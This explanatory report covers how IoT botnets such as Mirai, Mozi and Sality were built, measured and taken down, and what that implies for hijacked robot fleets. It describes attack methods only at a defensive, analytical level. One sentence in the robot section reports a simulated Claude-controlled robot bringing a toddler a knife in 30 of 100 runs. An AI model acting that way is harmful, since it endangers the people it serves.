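# Lessons from large IoT botnets for hijacked fleets of networked robots

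## How botnets and robot fleets work

A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices controlled by one operator. Each hijacked device is called a bot, and its owner usually goes on using it without noticing anything wrong. Early botnets ran mostly on desktop computers. Malware for small Linux machines came to light in 2008, and since 2016 there have always been large botnets of household equipment such as routers, security cameras, video recorders and television boxes. Engineers call such equipment the Internet of Things, or IoT. The best-known example is Mirai, which spread through cameras and routers that still had their factory passwords. Its code was leaked, and much of the malware written since contains parts of it.

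Robot vacuums, mowers and walking robots are now used in homes and workplaces. They have motors and much the same electronics, including a small Linux computer and a wireless connection, and they use an account on the maker's servers.

### The life of a botnet

For *The Circle Of Life* (2021), Alrawi, Lever and colleagues collected more than 166,000 samples of IoT malware during 2019 and ran them on emulated devices to see what they did. A bot first scans internet addresses for devices that accept a factory password or have a known, unpatched flaw. The team saw no other ways in, and none of the flaws required anyone to click on anything. Between late 2016 and the end of 2019, security researchers reported 70 such flaws in use, across nine kinds of device. Some of the targets, such as smart-home hubs, normally sit behind a home router and are not directly exposed to the internet. A flaw is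 wormable if it lets one hijacked device infect the next without human help, and a botnet that uses one can grow very fast.

Once an intruder has access to a device, a script downloads the main malware from a server. IoT devices use different processors, so the script often downloads versions for several of them and tries each in turn.

In most IoT botnets, the new bot then gets its orders from a command server, whose IP address is written into the malware. Of the roughly 100,000 malware samples that sent traffic to the internet, only about 7,300 looked up a domain name. A few malware families have no command server and form peer-to-peer botnets, in which the bots pass orders to one another.

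Persistence, the next stage, refers both to how long the malware stays on a device and to how long the botnet as a whole survives. Persistence on the device is often weak. Manufacturers tend to make the system files read-only, so the malware sits in temporary memory, which a restart wipes. Some samples get round this by installing themselves among the start-up programs, but Alrawi and colleagues judge that a reboot would clean most infections. A reboot does not change the factory password, however, so the botnet may find the device in its next scan and reinfect it. An earlier measurement, from 2017 and 2018, put the reinfection rate at 5 per cent. Alrawi and colleagues speculate that the rate is now much higher.

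Whole botnets can be just as short-lived. In *Disposable Botnets*, Tanabe, Watanabe and colleagues (2022) used decoy devices to catch 64,260 malware samples and trace 4,736 command servers between 2016 and 2021. Around 70 per cent of the download and command servers were active for five days or less. The team also ran 50 samples for up to a week each, watching for a day after a sample lost its command server, and found no sign of an operator moving bots to a new one. They infer that operators let a botnet die and build the next from scratch, which is easy when weak devices are so plentiful. Fifty samples is a small number, though, and some operators now do more to keep their bots. According to Cloudflare's *Aisuru botnet* (2025), bots in that botnet look up the current command server in a public record that the operator can change.

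Botnet operators traditionally make money by selling DDoS (distributed denial of service) attacks, in which many devices flood a target with traffic until it stops working. The largest floods are usually measured in terabits per second (Tbps). Cloudflare, a company that shields websites from them, recorded one of 29.7 Tbps in October 2025. Operators also sell residential proxy services, which rent out home internet connections so that a customer's traffic seems to come from a household. Alrawi and colleagues found malware samples that set up proxies, others that mined cryptocurrency, and some that tried to wipe the device they were on. They never saw a live flood in the laboratory, so their evidence for floods is the attack routines in the code.

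### Where defenders can act

Defenders can target the operator, the command channel or the device. A takedown is a coordinated action to cut an operator off from the bots, and it may combine these approaches. In March 2026 the U.S. Justice Department joined a court-authorised operation against the command infrastructure of four IoT botnets, while Canadian and German authorities acted against the people who ran them. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the American warrants covered domains and virtual servers.

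Seizure of that kind takes away the machines and domain names an operator was using. An operator who is still free can rent others, and even after an arrest, someone else can take over the same vulnerable devices. The effect also depends on what the police seize. Alrawi and colleagues followed two malware domains that stayed up for about 16 and 6 days and were used only to distribute the malware. Existing bots received commands from a numerical address written into the malware, so losing the domain slowed recruitment but didn't disrupt the existing botnet.

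Instead of only shutting down a botnet's server, defenders can redirect the bots to a server of their own, called a sinkhole, where the bots get no orders and the defenders can count them. *Sinkhole Event and HTTP Event Reports March 2022* (2022), from Shadowserver, a non-profit that runs many sinkholes, explains that defenders typically take over a domain name. It also lists rarer methods, such as poisoning a peer-to-peer botnet or redirecting internet routes. Defenders need these rarer methods when the bots carry only a numerical address, because there is no domain to take over. Sinkholing leaves the malware on the devices, so someone has to keep the sinkhole running for as long as they stay infected. When defenders sinkholed VPNFilter, a strain of router malware, they saw more than 14,000 infected networks in the first two months, and the security company Trend Micro was still finding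 compromised routers two years later.

Null-routing is a blunter method, in which network operators discard all traffic to a command server's address so that bots cannot reach it. It requires no control over the server, but it does require the cooperation of the networks in between, and any that do not take part still carry the traffic. It can disable a botnet of the kind Tanabe and colleagues describe, in which each program contains one fixed address. It disrupts Aisuru only briefly, since its operator only has to edit the public record. A peer-to-peer botnet has no central address to block.

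Only fixing the device itself removes the weakness, and this is slow because there are many owners and most don't know anything is wrong. Alrawi and colleagues suggest that internet providers could put infected customers on a restricted connection, called a "walled garden", or even intercept the malware's traffic and send back a program that cleans the device. The second idea would change people's equipment without asking them, and the researchers say it needs careful planning.

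### Counting bots

Krebs on Security reported more than three million compromised devices in the four botnets of March 2026. A few months earlier, Cloudflare had estimated Aisuru, one of the four, at about 500,000 devices. Both figures can be right, because a count of all devices ever infected is normally higher than a count of those currently under control.

Most bots have no permanent serial number that an outsider can read. Researchers instead see internet addresses, which change on home connections; some providers assign a new one every 24 hours. Adding up the addresses seen over a month therefore counts the same camera repeatedly. Counting only the addresses online at one moment gives too low a total, because people switch equipment off and night falls at different times in different countries.

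Böck, Levin and colleagues, in *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses*, worked out a correction. Suppose a provider lets customers keep an address for *d* days, and researchers see *A* of its addresses over a window of *T* days. The number of devices is then about

*A* × *d* / (*d* + *T*).

If addresses change daily, 29 addresses in a 28-day window count as one device, because the window rarely opens at the exact moment an address changes. In practice, how long a device keeps an address varies even within one provider, so the method uses measured durations to calculate the average fraction of a device that each address represents. It does this for each provider and adds up the results. The team tested the method on a worldwide network of volunteer-hosted measuring devices, whose permanent identifiers gave the true count. Over 28 days, counting addresses gave 5.12 times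 the true number of devices, while the corrected estimate was 0.91 times the true number.

They then applied it to Mirai bots in 38 networks in February 2018. The bots had been detected because they scanned a large block of monitored addresses.

| Mirai in 38 networks (Böck and colleagues) | 1 day (average) | 7 days (average) | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct addresses seen | 3,387 | 11,396 | 37,389 |
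| Most addresses online at once | 1,700 | 1,972 | 2,335 |
| Estimated devices | 2,980 | 5,769 | 8,654 |

Estimates of the botnet's size in the same month thus range from 2,335 to 37,389, a factor of sixteen, depending on the method. The best guess of the three is 8,654, which is probably low because a device infected for one afternoon counts as a fraction of a device, and several bots behind one home router share a single address. The 38 networks also held under 4 per cent of the roughly one million Mirai addresses in the full data.

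The right figure depends on the purpose. The strength of a flood depends on the bots online at that moment, while a clean-up has to reach every device that is still infected or vulnerable, including those switched off. Changing addresses also make it harder to tell whether a countermeasure worked. Cloudflare found that 74 per cent of the addresses attacking for Aisuru were active for two days or less, and an address may become inactive because the device rebooted, someone unplugged it for the weekend, or the provider routinely reassigned the address.

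### The parts of a robot fleet

Makers of networked robots rarely have this counting problem, because each machine normally logs in to the maker's servers under its own identity. A fleet is all the machines of one kind that share a maker's software, servers or credentials.

Each robot has an onboard computer, usually running Linux. The computer also runs middleware, which carries messages between the programs for seeing, planning and moving. Much of the field uses the Robot Operating System (ROS) family of middleware. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 89 studies of humanoid-robot security and sorted 39 known attacks into seven layers, from the joints and motors at the bottom to the robot's interactions with people at the top. The review found that security problems clustered at the boundaries between layers. It also points out that strangers can walk up to a humanoid at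 work, unlike a server in a locked room. The researchers knew of no major public attack on humanoids at the time, so the 39 attacks are ones that studies have shown to be possible.

A robot fleet also includes systems outside the robots themselves. A new robot vacuum, for example, does not have the password for the home network, so the owner's phone sends it the password over a short-range link such as Bluetooth. During this wireless set-up, anyone within radio range could try to connect for as long as the link is open.

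The owner of a robot vacuum can start it from an app while at work. Home routers block most uninvited connections, so the app usually reaches the vacuum through a message broker, the maker's server that passes messages between machines and their owners' apps. The vacuum keeps a connection open to the broker, which forwards the app's "start" command. Before the command goes through, the maker's system should check that the sender is a genuine customer and that the vacuum belongs to that customer. If the maker has left out the second check, a flaw engineers call a missing ownership check, any customer's account may be enough to reach other people's machines.

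Makers can repair a flaw across a fleet in days by sending new software through the network (an over-the-air update), if the machines are switched on and accept software only from the maker. Many makers also keep remote support access, which lets their technicians log in to a customer's machine and look for faults. An owner may never learn that this access exists.

On a carefully designed robot, the emergency stop button cuts power to the motors through a circuit that software cannot override. On others, the button sends a signal to the onboard computer, and software controls the response. Makers may also be able to stop every machine in a fleet at once. This would be a nuisance with robot vacuums, but stopping a car on a motorway could be worse than the fault the stop was meant to contain.

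The newest part is the AI model that plans or steers. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, distinguish models built for robots, which turn text and camera images directly into movement, from general-purpose models used for the same work. In July 2026 Anthropic found that general-purpose models mostly failed when they drove the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the best general-purpose model succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes with a simulated humanoid. If the model runs in a data centre, the robot depends on one more remote server. Such models also make mistakes without an intruder, so odd behaviour in a single robot is poor evidence of a hijacking. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues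 had Claude models control a simulated robot in everyday situations, one of them brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

A robot fleet's message broker does the same job as a botnet's command server. Thousands of machines connect to it and act on what it sends. A botnet's operator has to build this network one device at a time and keeps losing devices to reboots, whereas a robot maker builds it on purpose and it stays in place for years. The maker can use it to repair the robots, an option that no camera botnet's victims had, but an intruder who gets into the maker's servers gains a fleet that is already assembled. Hijacked cameras mostly harm people elsewhere by flooding their systems with traffic, but a hijacked mower can hurt anyone standing next to it.

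## Mirai: cameras and routers with default passwords

Mirai appeared on 1 August 2016. Over the next seven months it infected several hundred thousand cameras, video recorders and routers, which its operators used to take some of the internet's best-known sites offline. The fullest account is *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (2017) by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, who pooled data from universities, internet companies and some of the victims.

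### How the researchers watched it

Mirai bots looked for new devices by sending probes to random internet addresses. Researchers observed these probes with a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million addresses that passively records incoming traffic. Mirai's code always put the destination address in a field that normally holds a random number, which distinguished its probes from other traffic. The telescope recorded 116.2 billion probes with this pattern, while chance alone would have produced about 86.

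The probes came from 55.4 million IP addresses. Home IP addresses change too often for that total to show how many devices were infected, so the team counted the addresses scanning at the start of each hour. This count peaked at about 600,000. It may be a little low because it leaves out bots that had stopped scanning to carry out an attack.

To identify the infected devices, the researchers used Censys, a service that scans the whole internet and records how devices respond. They kept only responses recorded within twenty minutes of a Mirai scan from the same address, before that address was likely to pass to another customer. They also collected 1,028 samples of the malware, some caught by decoy devices. Akamai, a company that protects websites, ran a program that imitated a bot and logged the orders it received from command servers.

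### How fast it grew

The first sign of Mirai was a two-hour scan from a single address at an American hosting company. The botnet appeared about forty minutes after the scan stopped.

| Time | Devices infected (Antonakakis and colleagues) |
|---|---|
| First minute | 834 |
| First 10 minutes | 11,000 |
| First 20 hours | 64,500 |
| September 2016 | 200,000–300,000 |
| End of November 2016 | 600,000 (brief peak) |
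| End of February 2017 | about 100,000 |

At first the number of Mirai bots doubled roughly every 75 minutes. Earlier worms on ordinary computers spread faster, with Code Red doubling every 37 minutes and Blaster every 9. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that the devices were slow, that many password guesses failed, or that the server installing the malware couldn't keep up. Most bots scanned at under 250 bytes per second, about 6,000 times slower than machines infected with the Slammer worm.

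### Why 62 passwords were enough

When a bot found a device that offered a remote login, it tried ten username and password pairs, picked at random from a list of 62. If one worked, the bot reported the device to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. If all pairs were equally likely to be picked, a bot had about a one-in-six chance of getting into a device whose password was on the list. This was enough because other bots would soon try the same device.

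Mirai's password list could be short because makers gave every unit of a model the same factory password, so one entry could open every internet-reachable camera of that model. The researchers traced the passwords in their samples to 84 devices or makers. A few large manufacturers, including Dahua, Huawei and ZTE, made the largest share of the infected devices they could identify. Simple code that ran on many kinds of hardware also helped Mirai spread.

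Changing the password did not protect some devices. The journalist Brian Krebs, quoting Zach Wikholm of the security firm Flashpoint, explained why on Krebs on Security (2016). On certain cheap cameras and recorders, the owner could change the password on the settings page, but a separate text-based login kept the factory password built into the device's software.

Early press reports described Mirai as a botnet of cameras and video recorders, but Antonakakis and colleagues also found many routers. Cameras and recorders made up 37 per cent of the infected devices that answered as secure web servers, and routers made up 6 per cent. Routers were half of those that answered as file servers. The team could identify only about a third of the answers, so the exact mix is unknown.

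The bots were also concentrated in a few countries and networks. On 21 September 2016, 41.5 per cent of them were in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam, and 44 per cent were on ten networks.

### A botnet that outlived its infections

Like typical IoT malware, Mirai did not survive a restart, because it deleted its own file once it was running. While it ran, it shut down the remote login it had come through and killed rival malware. A restart reopened the login, and experts told Krebs on Security that a device could be infected again within minutes unless its owner changed the password.

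The telescope data fit this account. The botnet held at 200,000 to 300,000 devices through September, although it lost a bot each time an infected device restarted. But hourly counts can't show whether the same devices were repeatedly reinfected or new ones replaced them.

Network operators probably did the most to shrink Mirai. Between 21 September 2016 and 28 February 2017 the number of bots fell by about 230,000. Three networks accounted for 30 per cent of that fall: Telefónica Colombia lost 98.5 per cent of its bots, VNPT in Vietnam 90 per cent and Claro 80 per cent. Antonakakis and colleagues inferred that the operators had stepped in, and thousands of separate owners seem unlikely to have produced drops that steep. In late September 2016 Mirai's author complained that internet providers were "cleaning up their act" and that his usual maximum had fallen from 380,000 bots to about 300,000.

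### The floods of autumn 2016

Attacks on the French hosting company OVH began on 18 September. According to HotHardware's *Latest IoT DDoS Attack Dwarfs Krebs Takedown At Nearly 1Tbps*, OVH's founder, Octave Klaba, reported a peak of 0.99 Tbps from two simultaneous floods on 20 September and counted 145,607 participating cameras and recorders. Antonakakis and colleagues attribute the attack to the original Mirai botnet, though Akamai only began logging attack commands a week later.

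On 21 September, a 0.62 Tbps DDoS attack hit Krebs on Security. The site had been through 269 DDoS attacks in four years, and this one was 35 times the average size. Of the 12,847 attacking addresses that Akamai recorded, 96.4 per cent had also sent Mirai's distinctive scanning probes. The site was down for nearly four days (Krebs on Security, 2018).

The attack on Dyn on 21 October affected far more people. Dyn ran servers that translate website names into internet addresses, and when they faltered, many users couldn't reach Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter. Akamai's imitation bot logged 23 orders to attack Dyn in under six hours. Mirai may not have been the only source of the attack, since only 71 per cent of the attacking addresses matched known Mirai scanners. At first, a "retry storm" of repeated requests made the botnet look much bigger to Dyn. NH Business Review's *Dyn issues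 analysis of ‘complex and sophisticated’ cyberattacks* reported that the company later put the number of malicious devices at up to 100,000.

Antonakakis and colleagues conclude that the operator who attacked Dyn was probably after gaming companies and hit Dyn's other customers by accident. The Dyn addresses under attack all belonged to name servers for Sony's PlayStation network, and in the same hours the operator also attacked Xbox Live and other game servers.

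### The Deutsche Telekom outage

In late November some Mirai operators also began exploiting a flaw in the interface that internet providers use to maintain home routers remotely. This caused the jump to 600,000 bots. On 27 November many Deutsche Telekom customers in Germany lost their connections, and about 900,000 had trouble in all.

Accounts differ on whether the botnet infected the routers. Antonakakis and colleagues write that the routers had the flaw and that the botnet spread through it. Deutsche Telekom says in *The "open interface" myth* that the flaw was in another maker's router, which the company did not use, and that the malware could not run on its own models. It says the flood of connection attempts crashed some of them. A test by the security firm Comsecuris supports the company's account. As the SANS Internet Storm Center reported, the firm found that one of the affected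 models was not vulnerable but tended to hang under moderate load.

If Deutsche Telekom is right that its routers never joined the botnet, patching them can't explain the fall after the November peak, though the researchers thought this was the best explanation. The extra bots were more likely in other networks. Ireland's Eircom and Britain's TalkTalk were among the most infected networks in late November and had dropped back by 10 December.

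Deutsche Telekom first filtered out traffic to the maintenance interface in its own network. It then worked with the router makers on software updates and asked customers to unplug and restart their routers so that the new software would install. By 29 November, the number of affected customers had fallen to 400,000, according to Euronews (2016), but the company expected to need a few more days to reach the last router. Few victims have Deutsche Telekom's advantages, since it ran the network and could update the routers remotely, through the same kind of interface that had been attacked.

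Nobody seems to have intended the outage. The company says it was not the main target, and whoever sent the malware wanted working bots. Hundreds of thousands of routers failed together because they shared a weakness under load. Robots of the same model would also share such weaknesses, so an intruder could stop them without gaining control of them.

### The code release and the prosecutions

On 30 September 2016, nine days after the flood against Krebs, someone using the name Anna-senpai posted Mirai's source code on a hacking forum. He wrote that he had made his money and that the security industry was now paying attention. Krebs suspected another motive, which was to spread the code so widely that having a copy would no longer point to its author.

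Other people soon used the released code. By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had found 33 groups of command servers with no infrastructure in common, and 48 new password lists. The Dyn flood, three weeks after the release, came from a different group than the flood against Krebs. The operators also attacked one another. Of the 484 command-server addresses that Akamai logged, 47 were targets of Mirai attacks.

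Anna-senpai was Paras Jha of New Jersey, who was 21 when he pleaded guilty in December 2017. The Justice Department (2017) said that Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman had built Mirai and that their involvement ended when Jha posted the code. Jha and Norman then ran another botnet, of more than 100,000 devices, to fake clicks on advertisements.

German police looking for the person behind the router attack asked Shadowserver to help with a botnet known as "Mirai Botnet #14", which the group sinkholed over Christmas 2016. According to Shadowserver Foundation's *Mirai Botnet #14* (2019), British officers arrested Daniel Kaye at Luton Airport in February 2017. Besides carrying out the router attack, he had taken money to flood Lonestar, a Liberian phone company, with traffic. Krebs on Security (2019) reported that this brought down internet access across much of Liberia, but Antonakakis and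 colleagues, who counted 616 attacks on Lonestar, could not tell how badly the country's internet access was affected.

Kenneth Schuchman and two associates later added features to Mirai's code and sold access to the resulting botnets, including Satori.

| Defendant | Role | Arrest or plea | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha, White, Norman | Created Mirai | Pleaded guilty, December 2017 | September 2018: five years' probation, 2,500 hours of community service and $127,000 in restitution each |
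| Kaye | Router attack; Lonestar floods | Arrested February 2017 | Germany, July 2017: 20 months, suspended. Britain, January 2019: 32 months in prison |
| Schuchman | Successor botnets | Arrested August 2018 | June 2020: 13 months in prison |

### Did the arrests end Mirai?

The dates alone make it unlikely that police action caused Mirai's decline. By the end of February 2017 the number of bots had fallen to about 100,000, and police had made their first arrest, of Kaye, only six days before the end of the data. The three creators had given up Mirai months earlier, and their guilty pleas were most of a year away.

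In *Hackers’ Cooperation with FBI Leads to Substantial Assistance in Other Complex Cybercrime Investigations* (2018), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Alaska credited Jha, White and Norman with substantial help in other investigations, and the court made further cooperation part of their sentences. But the arrests left the code in circulation and the passwords on the devices unchanged. Schuchman's group was at work by August 2017 and went on to compromise hundreds of thousands of devices. After his own arrest, Schuchman continued criminal botnet activity while on pretrial release, according to the same office's *Washington Man Sentenced for Role in Developing “Mirai” Successor Botnets* (2020).

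Ten years later, Mirai's descendants still produce a large share of the world's flood traffic, even though the authorities disrupted one of the largest, Aisuru, in March 2026. Cloudflare (2026) classed 46.5 per cent of the network-layer traffic it blocked in the third quarter of 2026 as Mirai. Network-layer floods are meant to fill a victim's connection with traffic. The longest Mirai attack of the quarter lasted almost 50 hours. Cloudflare also listed Dysphoria and Evooo1Bot among the new IoT botnet variants.

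Cloudflare's 46.5 per cent must cover more than August. The report gives it in the same sentence as that month's peak of 57.23 petabytes, but August accounted for only 21 per cent of the quarter's 272.6 petabytes. The figure is a share of bytes, which a few very large floods can dominate, while 98 per cent of the quarter's network-layer attacks stayed under 1 gigabit per second. It also covers many botnets with different operators and doesn't mean that the 2016 botnet survived.

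One quarter may not be typical. Cloudflare (2026) had described a shift in the first half of the year from botnet floods towards reflection, in which attackers send small requests in the victim's name to other people's servers, which send much larger replies to the victim.

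## Mozi and Sality: botnets without a central server

*The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) traces two later IoT botnets, Hajime and Mozi, to Mirai's password-guessing code. The developers of Hajime and Mozi replaced Mirai's command servers with peer-to-peer control.

### How orders travel between bots

Each bot in a peer-to-peer botnet keeps a list of some of the others, which in Mozi holds 128 entries. The operator gives a new order to a few bots, which pass it to bots that contact them. When a Mozi bot requests the addresses of more bots from another, it has a one-in-three chance of getting the current orders instead. After enough of these exchanges, the order has reached most of the botnet.

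New Hajime and Mozi bots find their first contacts through the public directory of BitTorrent, a file-sharing system whose users' computers help one another locate files. Defenders can't close this directory, a distributed hash table (DHT), without harming many people who have nothing to do with the botnet. Mozi bots also carry a copy of the malware and send it directly to the devices they break into, so police have no download server to seize, and confiscating one machine removes only one bot.

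Anyone can join a botnet that has no central server, so the operator has to stop rivals and police from issuing orders. Hajime and Mozi both do this with digital signatures. The operator signs each order with a private key, and every bot checks the signature with the matching public key, which can't be used to sign new orders. A defender could therefore contact every bot in Mozi and still be unable to order any of them to stop.

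Peer-to-peer control also has drawbacks for the operator. Researchers can join the network too, and Böck and colleagues tracked both botnets for more than eight months by posing as bots. Orders also spread slowly, which is a handicap in a DDoS attack. *The Mostly Dead Mozi and Its’ Lingering Bots*, by 360 Netlab, the research arm of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, describes how Mozi's developers dealt with this delay. They used the peer-to-peer network to send bots the address of an ordinary command server, which then directed the floods using Mirai's code. Seizing that server would interrupt the floods only until the operator announced another. Kimwolf, one of the four botnets that the authorities disrupted in March 2026, also has a command channel that is hard to seize, but of a different kind.

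### Mozi's growth and the reported arrests

360 Netlab discovered Mozi on 3 September 2019, when its monitoring system flagged a suspicious file. Most antivirus programs misidentified it as Gafgyt, an older strain whose code it partly reused, according to 360 Netlab's *Mozi, Another Botnet Using DHT*. Böck and colleagues list 15 methods Mozi uses to infect devices. Three involve guessing passwords, and most of the others exploit known flaws in routers, modems and video recorders. Mozi also copies itself into a device's start-up folders, so unlike Mirai it survives a restart.

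Mozi grew quickly. IBM researchers McMillen, Gao and DeBeck attributed nearly 90 per cent of the IoT network traffic they observed between October 2019 and June 2020 to it (*A new botnet attack just mozied into town*). Total botnet activity rose sharply in the same period, so they concluded that Mozi had added to the traffic from other botnets without driving them out.

Estimates of Mozi's size differ widely. Paganini (2023), in *Who is behind the Mozi Botnet kill switch?*, reports more than 1.5 million infected systems, 830,000 of them in China. That is a cumulative total over Mozi's lifetime. Studies that counted infected devices daily found an average of 10,000 to 20,000 in 2019 and about 17,000 in 2022.

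In August 2021, 360 Netlab announced that Chinese police had Mozi's authors in custody and that it had given technical help throughout. The Hacker News (2021) dated the arrests to June. According to The Record's *Mozi botnet authors arrested in China*, the Chinese authorities published neither names nor details, so the account relies on 360 Netlab. But the company knew the botnet well, and in September 2020 it had gained access to the statistics that Mozi's operators kept on their bots.

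Mozi kept spreading after the arrests because its bots could run without anyone directing them. 360 Netlab said that Mozi's developers had stopped updating the malware some time before, and it expected the botnet to shrink unevenly and survive for a long time.

### The 2023 shutdown

Two years later, Mozi's activity collapsed, in India on 8 August 2023 and in China on 16 August. *Who killed Mozi?*, a report by the Slovak security company ESET, attributes the collapse to an update sent through the botnet's own network. The sender told bots eight times to download and install a replacement for Mozi. The replacement stopped the original malware, switched off some remote-login services and blocked several routes into the device. A later version also contacted a remote server, probably so that the sender could count the devices it reached.

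ESET argues that an insider sent the update because it carried a valid signature made with the operators' private key and the replacement's code closely resembled Mozi's own. The evidence linking the update to the August collapse is weaker, because ESET only caught the update on 27 September, seven weeks after the drop in India.

ESET proposed two possible senders of the kill switch, Mozi's creators and the Chinese police. In ESET's *Infamous IoT botnet Mozi taken down via a kill switch* (2023), the researcher Ivan Bešina suggested that the police might have been "enlisting or forcing the cooperation" of the creators. He thought the one-week gap between the takedowns in India and China showed that the sender had acted deliberately.

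If 360 Netlab was right about the arrests, the police had been holding the people with the key since 2021, which favours the second explanation but doesn't explain why they would wait two years or start in India. The replacement also kept the foothold Mozi had used on each device, so its sender could perhaps have returned to the devices later. A criminal under pressure might have kept the foothold to avoid losing the devices for good, but police might also have kept it to prevent reinfection. A third party who had stolen both the key and the source code would also fit the evidence. Nobody has publicly established who sent the replacement.

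### What was left of Mozi

The shutdown clearly didn't eliminate Mozi, though many people thought it had. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen recorded the botnet's break-in attempts on monitored addresses and asked bots for their lists of other bots. In 2025 they found an average of 12,501 infected hosts a day, about three-quarters of the 2022 figure, although the methods differ too much for an exact comparison. The shutdown may have missed many devices, or Mozi may have reinfected devices whose owners had reset them.

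The surviving bots still follow old instructions. The team found five sets of instructions and five versions of the malware in circulation and saw no new ones appear. The most common instructions tell bots to report to a statistics service that now seems to be offline. Mohammed and colleagues warn that the operators could revive the botnet, because its bots would still accept an instruction signed with the right key.

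Half of the bots the researchers followed lasted less than about ten and a half hours. This probably understates how long devices stay infected, because the researchers tracked bots by identity number, and a Mozi bot takes a new number each time its device restarts. However, 83 bots stayed active throughout the measurement. They made up 0.02 per cent of the network, yet 71 per cent of the others had listed them as contacts. The researchers think removing such long-lived bots could badly damage the connections between the rest.

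Mozi also keeps infecting new devices. In September 2025 infections in Pakistan rose sharply, and infected addresses in one provider's network increased from 4 to 1,014. The team suspects that someone had connected old or discontinued equipment, which Mozi could enter through flaws that had been public for years.

### Sality

Sality infected Windows computers and predates IoT botnets. It began in 2003 as a virus that spread when people copied infected program files, and later became a peer-to-peer botnet that distributed other malware. Its operator used it for password theft, spam, proxy services and DDoS attacks, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*. For about the last eight years, it mainly installed a program that detected copied cryptocurrency addresses and replaced them with the thief's own. CrowdStrike, the security company that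 led the technical work against Sality, estimated that this brought in at least $150,000.

On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike cut the bots off from their operator. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* calls this a peer-to-peer sinkhole operation. American, Bulgarian, Hungarian and Romanian authorities also acted against web domains from which the bots could have downloaded new malware. The bots can no longer receive commands or new programs through the botnet. Kapko (2026), in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*, reported that CrowdStrike considered the separation permanent. The company did not need the operator's key because it sent the bots no commands.

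Kapko also wrote that Sality had infected more than 11 million devices. *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (The Sofia Globe, 2026) gives Europol's figure as 11 million unique IP addresses linked to the botnet to date, so the number of computers was probably far smaller. Europol put the peak at up to one million machines.

Sality had lost almost all of its bots before the takedown, probably as people replaced old computers. CrowdStrike initially counted more than 15,000 infected machines, 1.5 per cent of the peak. Smith's *Sality Botnet Disrupted, but Infected PCs Still Need Cleanup* puts the company's later count at more than 33,000, perhaps because computers that had been off on the day came back online. The takedown ended a botnet that police had been pursuing across borders since 2017.

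Malware already on a computer keeps running after the operator is cut off, so the program that swaps cryptocurrency addresses can presumably still divert payments. Sality can also spread through USB drives and shared folders without orders. Shadowserver is working with internet providers and national response teams to find and warn the owners of infected computers. Smith advises people with many infected programs to rebuild the computer from trusted copies, since the virus hides inside ordinary software. Police made no arrests, and the operator, whom CrowdStrike places in Russia's Bashkortostan region, can start again with new victims.

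### Hajime and vigilante repair

Hajime's author claimed to be repairing devices. The malware broke into them much as Mirai did, then blocked four routes that other malware was known to use. About every ten minutes, it displayed a signed message that began "Just a white hat [a well-intentioned hacker], securing some systems". Samuels (2017), writing for IBM, noted that Hajime had no DDoS code. The security company Kaspersky estimated that Hajime had infected up to 300,000 devices, according to Security Affairs. A later measurement, in the University of Maryland's *Internet of Things at UMD*, found a peak of more than 95,000 active bots.

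Hajime was a poor repair. It doesn't survive a restart, so a restarted device presumably loses its protection until Hajime breaks in again. One of the four routes Hajime blocked was the maintenance interface involved in the Deutsche Telekom outage, so it may have shut out the internet providers, who were best placed to fix the routers.

Hajime also reached only some of the vulnerable devices. It shared four infection methods with Mozi, and the two botnets' IP addresses overlapped by only 0.8 per cent. Mozi's other methods had been public for years, so an author who mainly wanted to protect devices could have added them to Hajime. Böck and colleagues suspect that botnet operators avoid one another's targets to have devices to themselves.

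The larger problem is that device owners had to trust Hajime's author. Symantec, another security company, pointed out that Hajime installed its own back door and that its author could turn the devices into a massive botnet by sending them new modules. Owners had not agreed to this and could not check who held the key. Hajime seems to have done little harm, but that reflects its author's choices and does not predict what the next person with the key would do.

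### When defenders may use the control channel

Mozi's operators built a channel that could change the software on every bot, and someone used it to shut down most of the bots. Sality's design protected its operator from server seizures for years, but the bots' reliance on one another gave CrowdStrike a way to isolate them. A peer-to-peer botnet is hard to seize piece by piece, but it can fail all at once if defenders obtain the operator's key or find a weakness in how the bots communicate.

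What defenders may do against a botnet depends on how much they alter other people's equipment. The Sality operation did not alter programs on the infected computers. In August 2023 the FBI went further and deleted malware from computers in the Qakbot botnet, as noted in Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights*, and American courts have approved similar clean-ups of routers. The Mozi update changed settings on devices in at least two countries, and BrickerBot, a vigilante program, took some devices offline altogether.

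The need for permission grows with each of these steps, because a mistake can do the owner more harm. Isolating a bot mainly harms the botnet's operator, but changing a device's settings can break something its owner relies on. Anyone who makes such a change should have legal authority where the device is, a tested way to undo the change and a means of telling the owner. The Mozi update did not visibly meet any of these conditions. If Chinese police sent it, they altered equipment in India, and an owner whose remote login stopped working had no one to ask. The same kind of change to a robot could do more harm by cutting off the app its owner uses to stop it.

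## VPNFilter, KV and Raptor Train: routers cleaned by court order

Whoever switched off Mozi changed settings on other people's devices without any visible legal authority. American investigators have obtained court orders to do this, mostly against botnets of home and office routers that the U.S. government attributes to Russian and Chinese state hackers. These groups mainly want routers to hide where their attacks come from. An intrusion that reaches an American company through a router in Houston looks like ordinary local traffic, and anyone who traces it finds a small business that knows nothing about it.

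### VPNFilter: a seized domain and a request to reboot

In August 2017 a woman in western Pennsylvania gave FBI agents her home router and let them monitor the traffic on her network. The FBI's Michael McKeown described in *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Seizure Warrant* how the router kept trying to reach one account on an image-hosting website. In March 2018 a security analyst showed the FBI samples of malware that contacted the same account.

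The VPNFilter malware had two main parts. A small first program survived a restart and fetched a second program, which did the spying. The first program looked for the download address in pictures on an image-hosting site. If that failed, it contacted a domain name the operators had registered.

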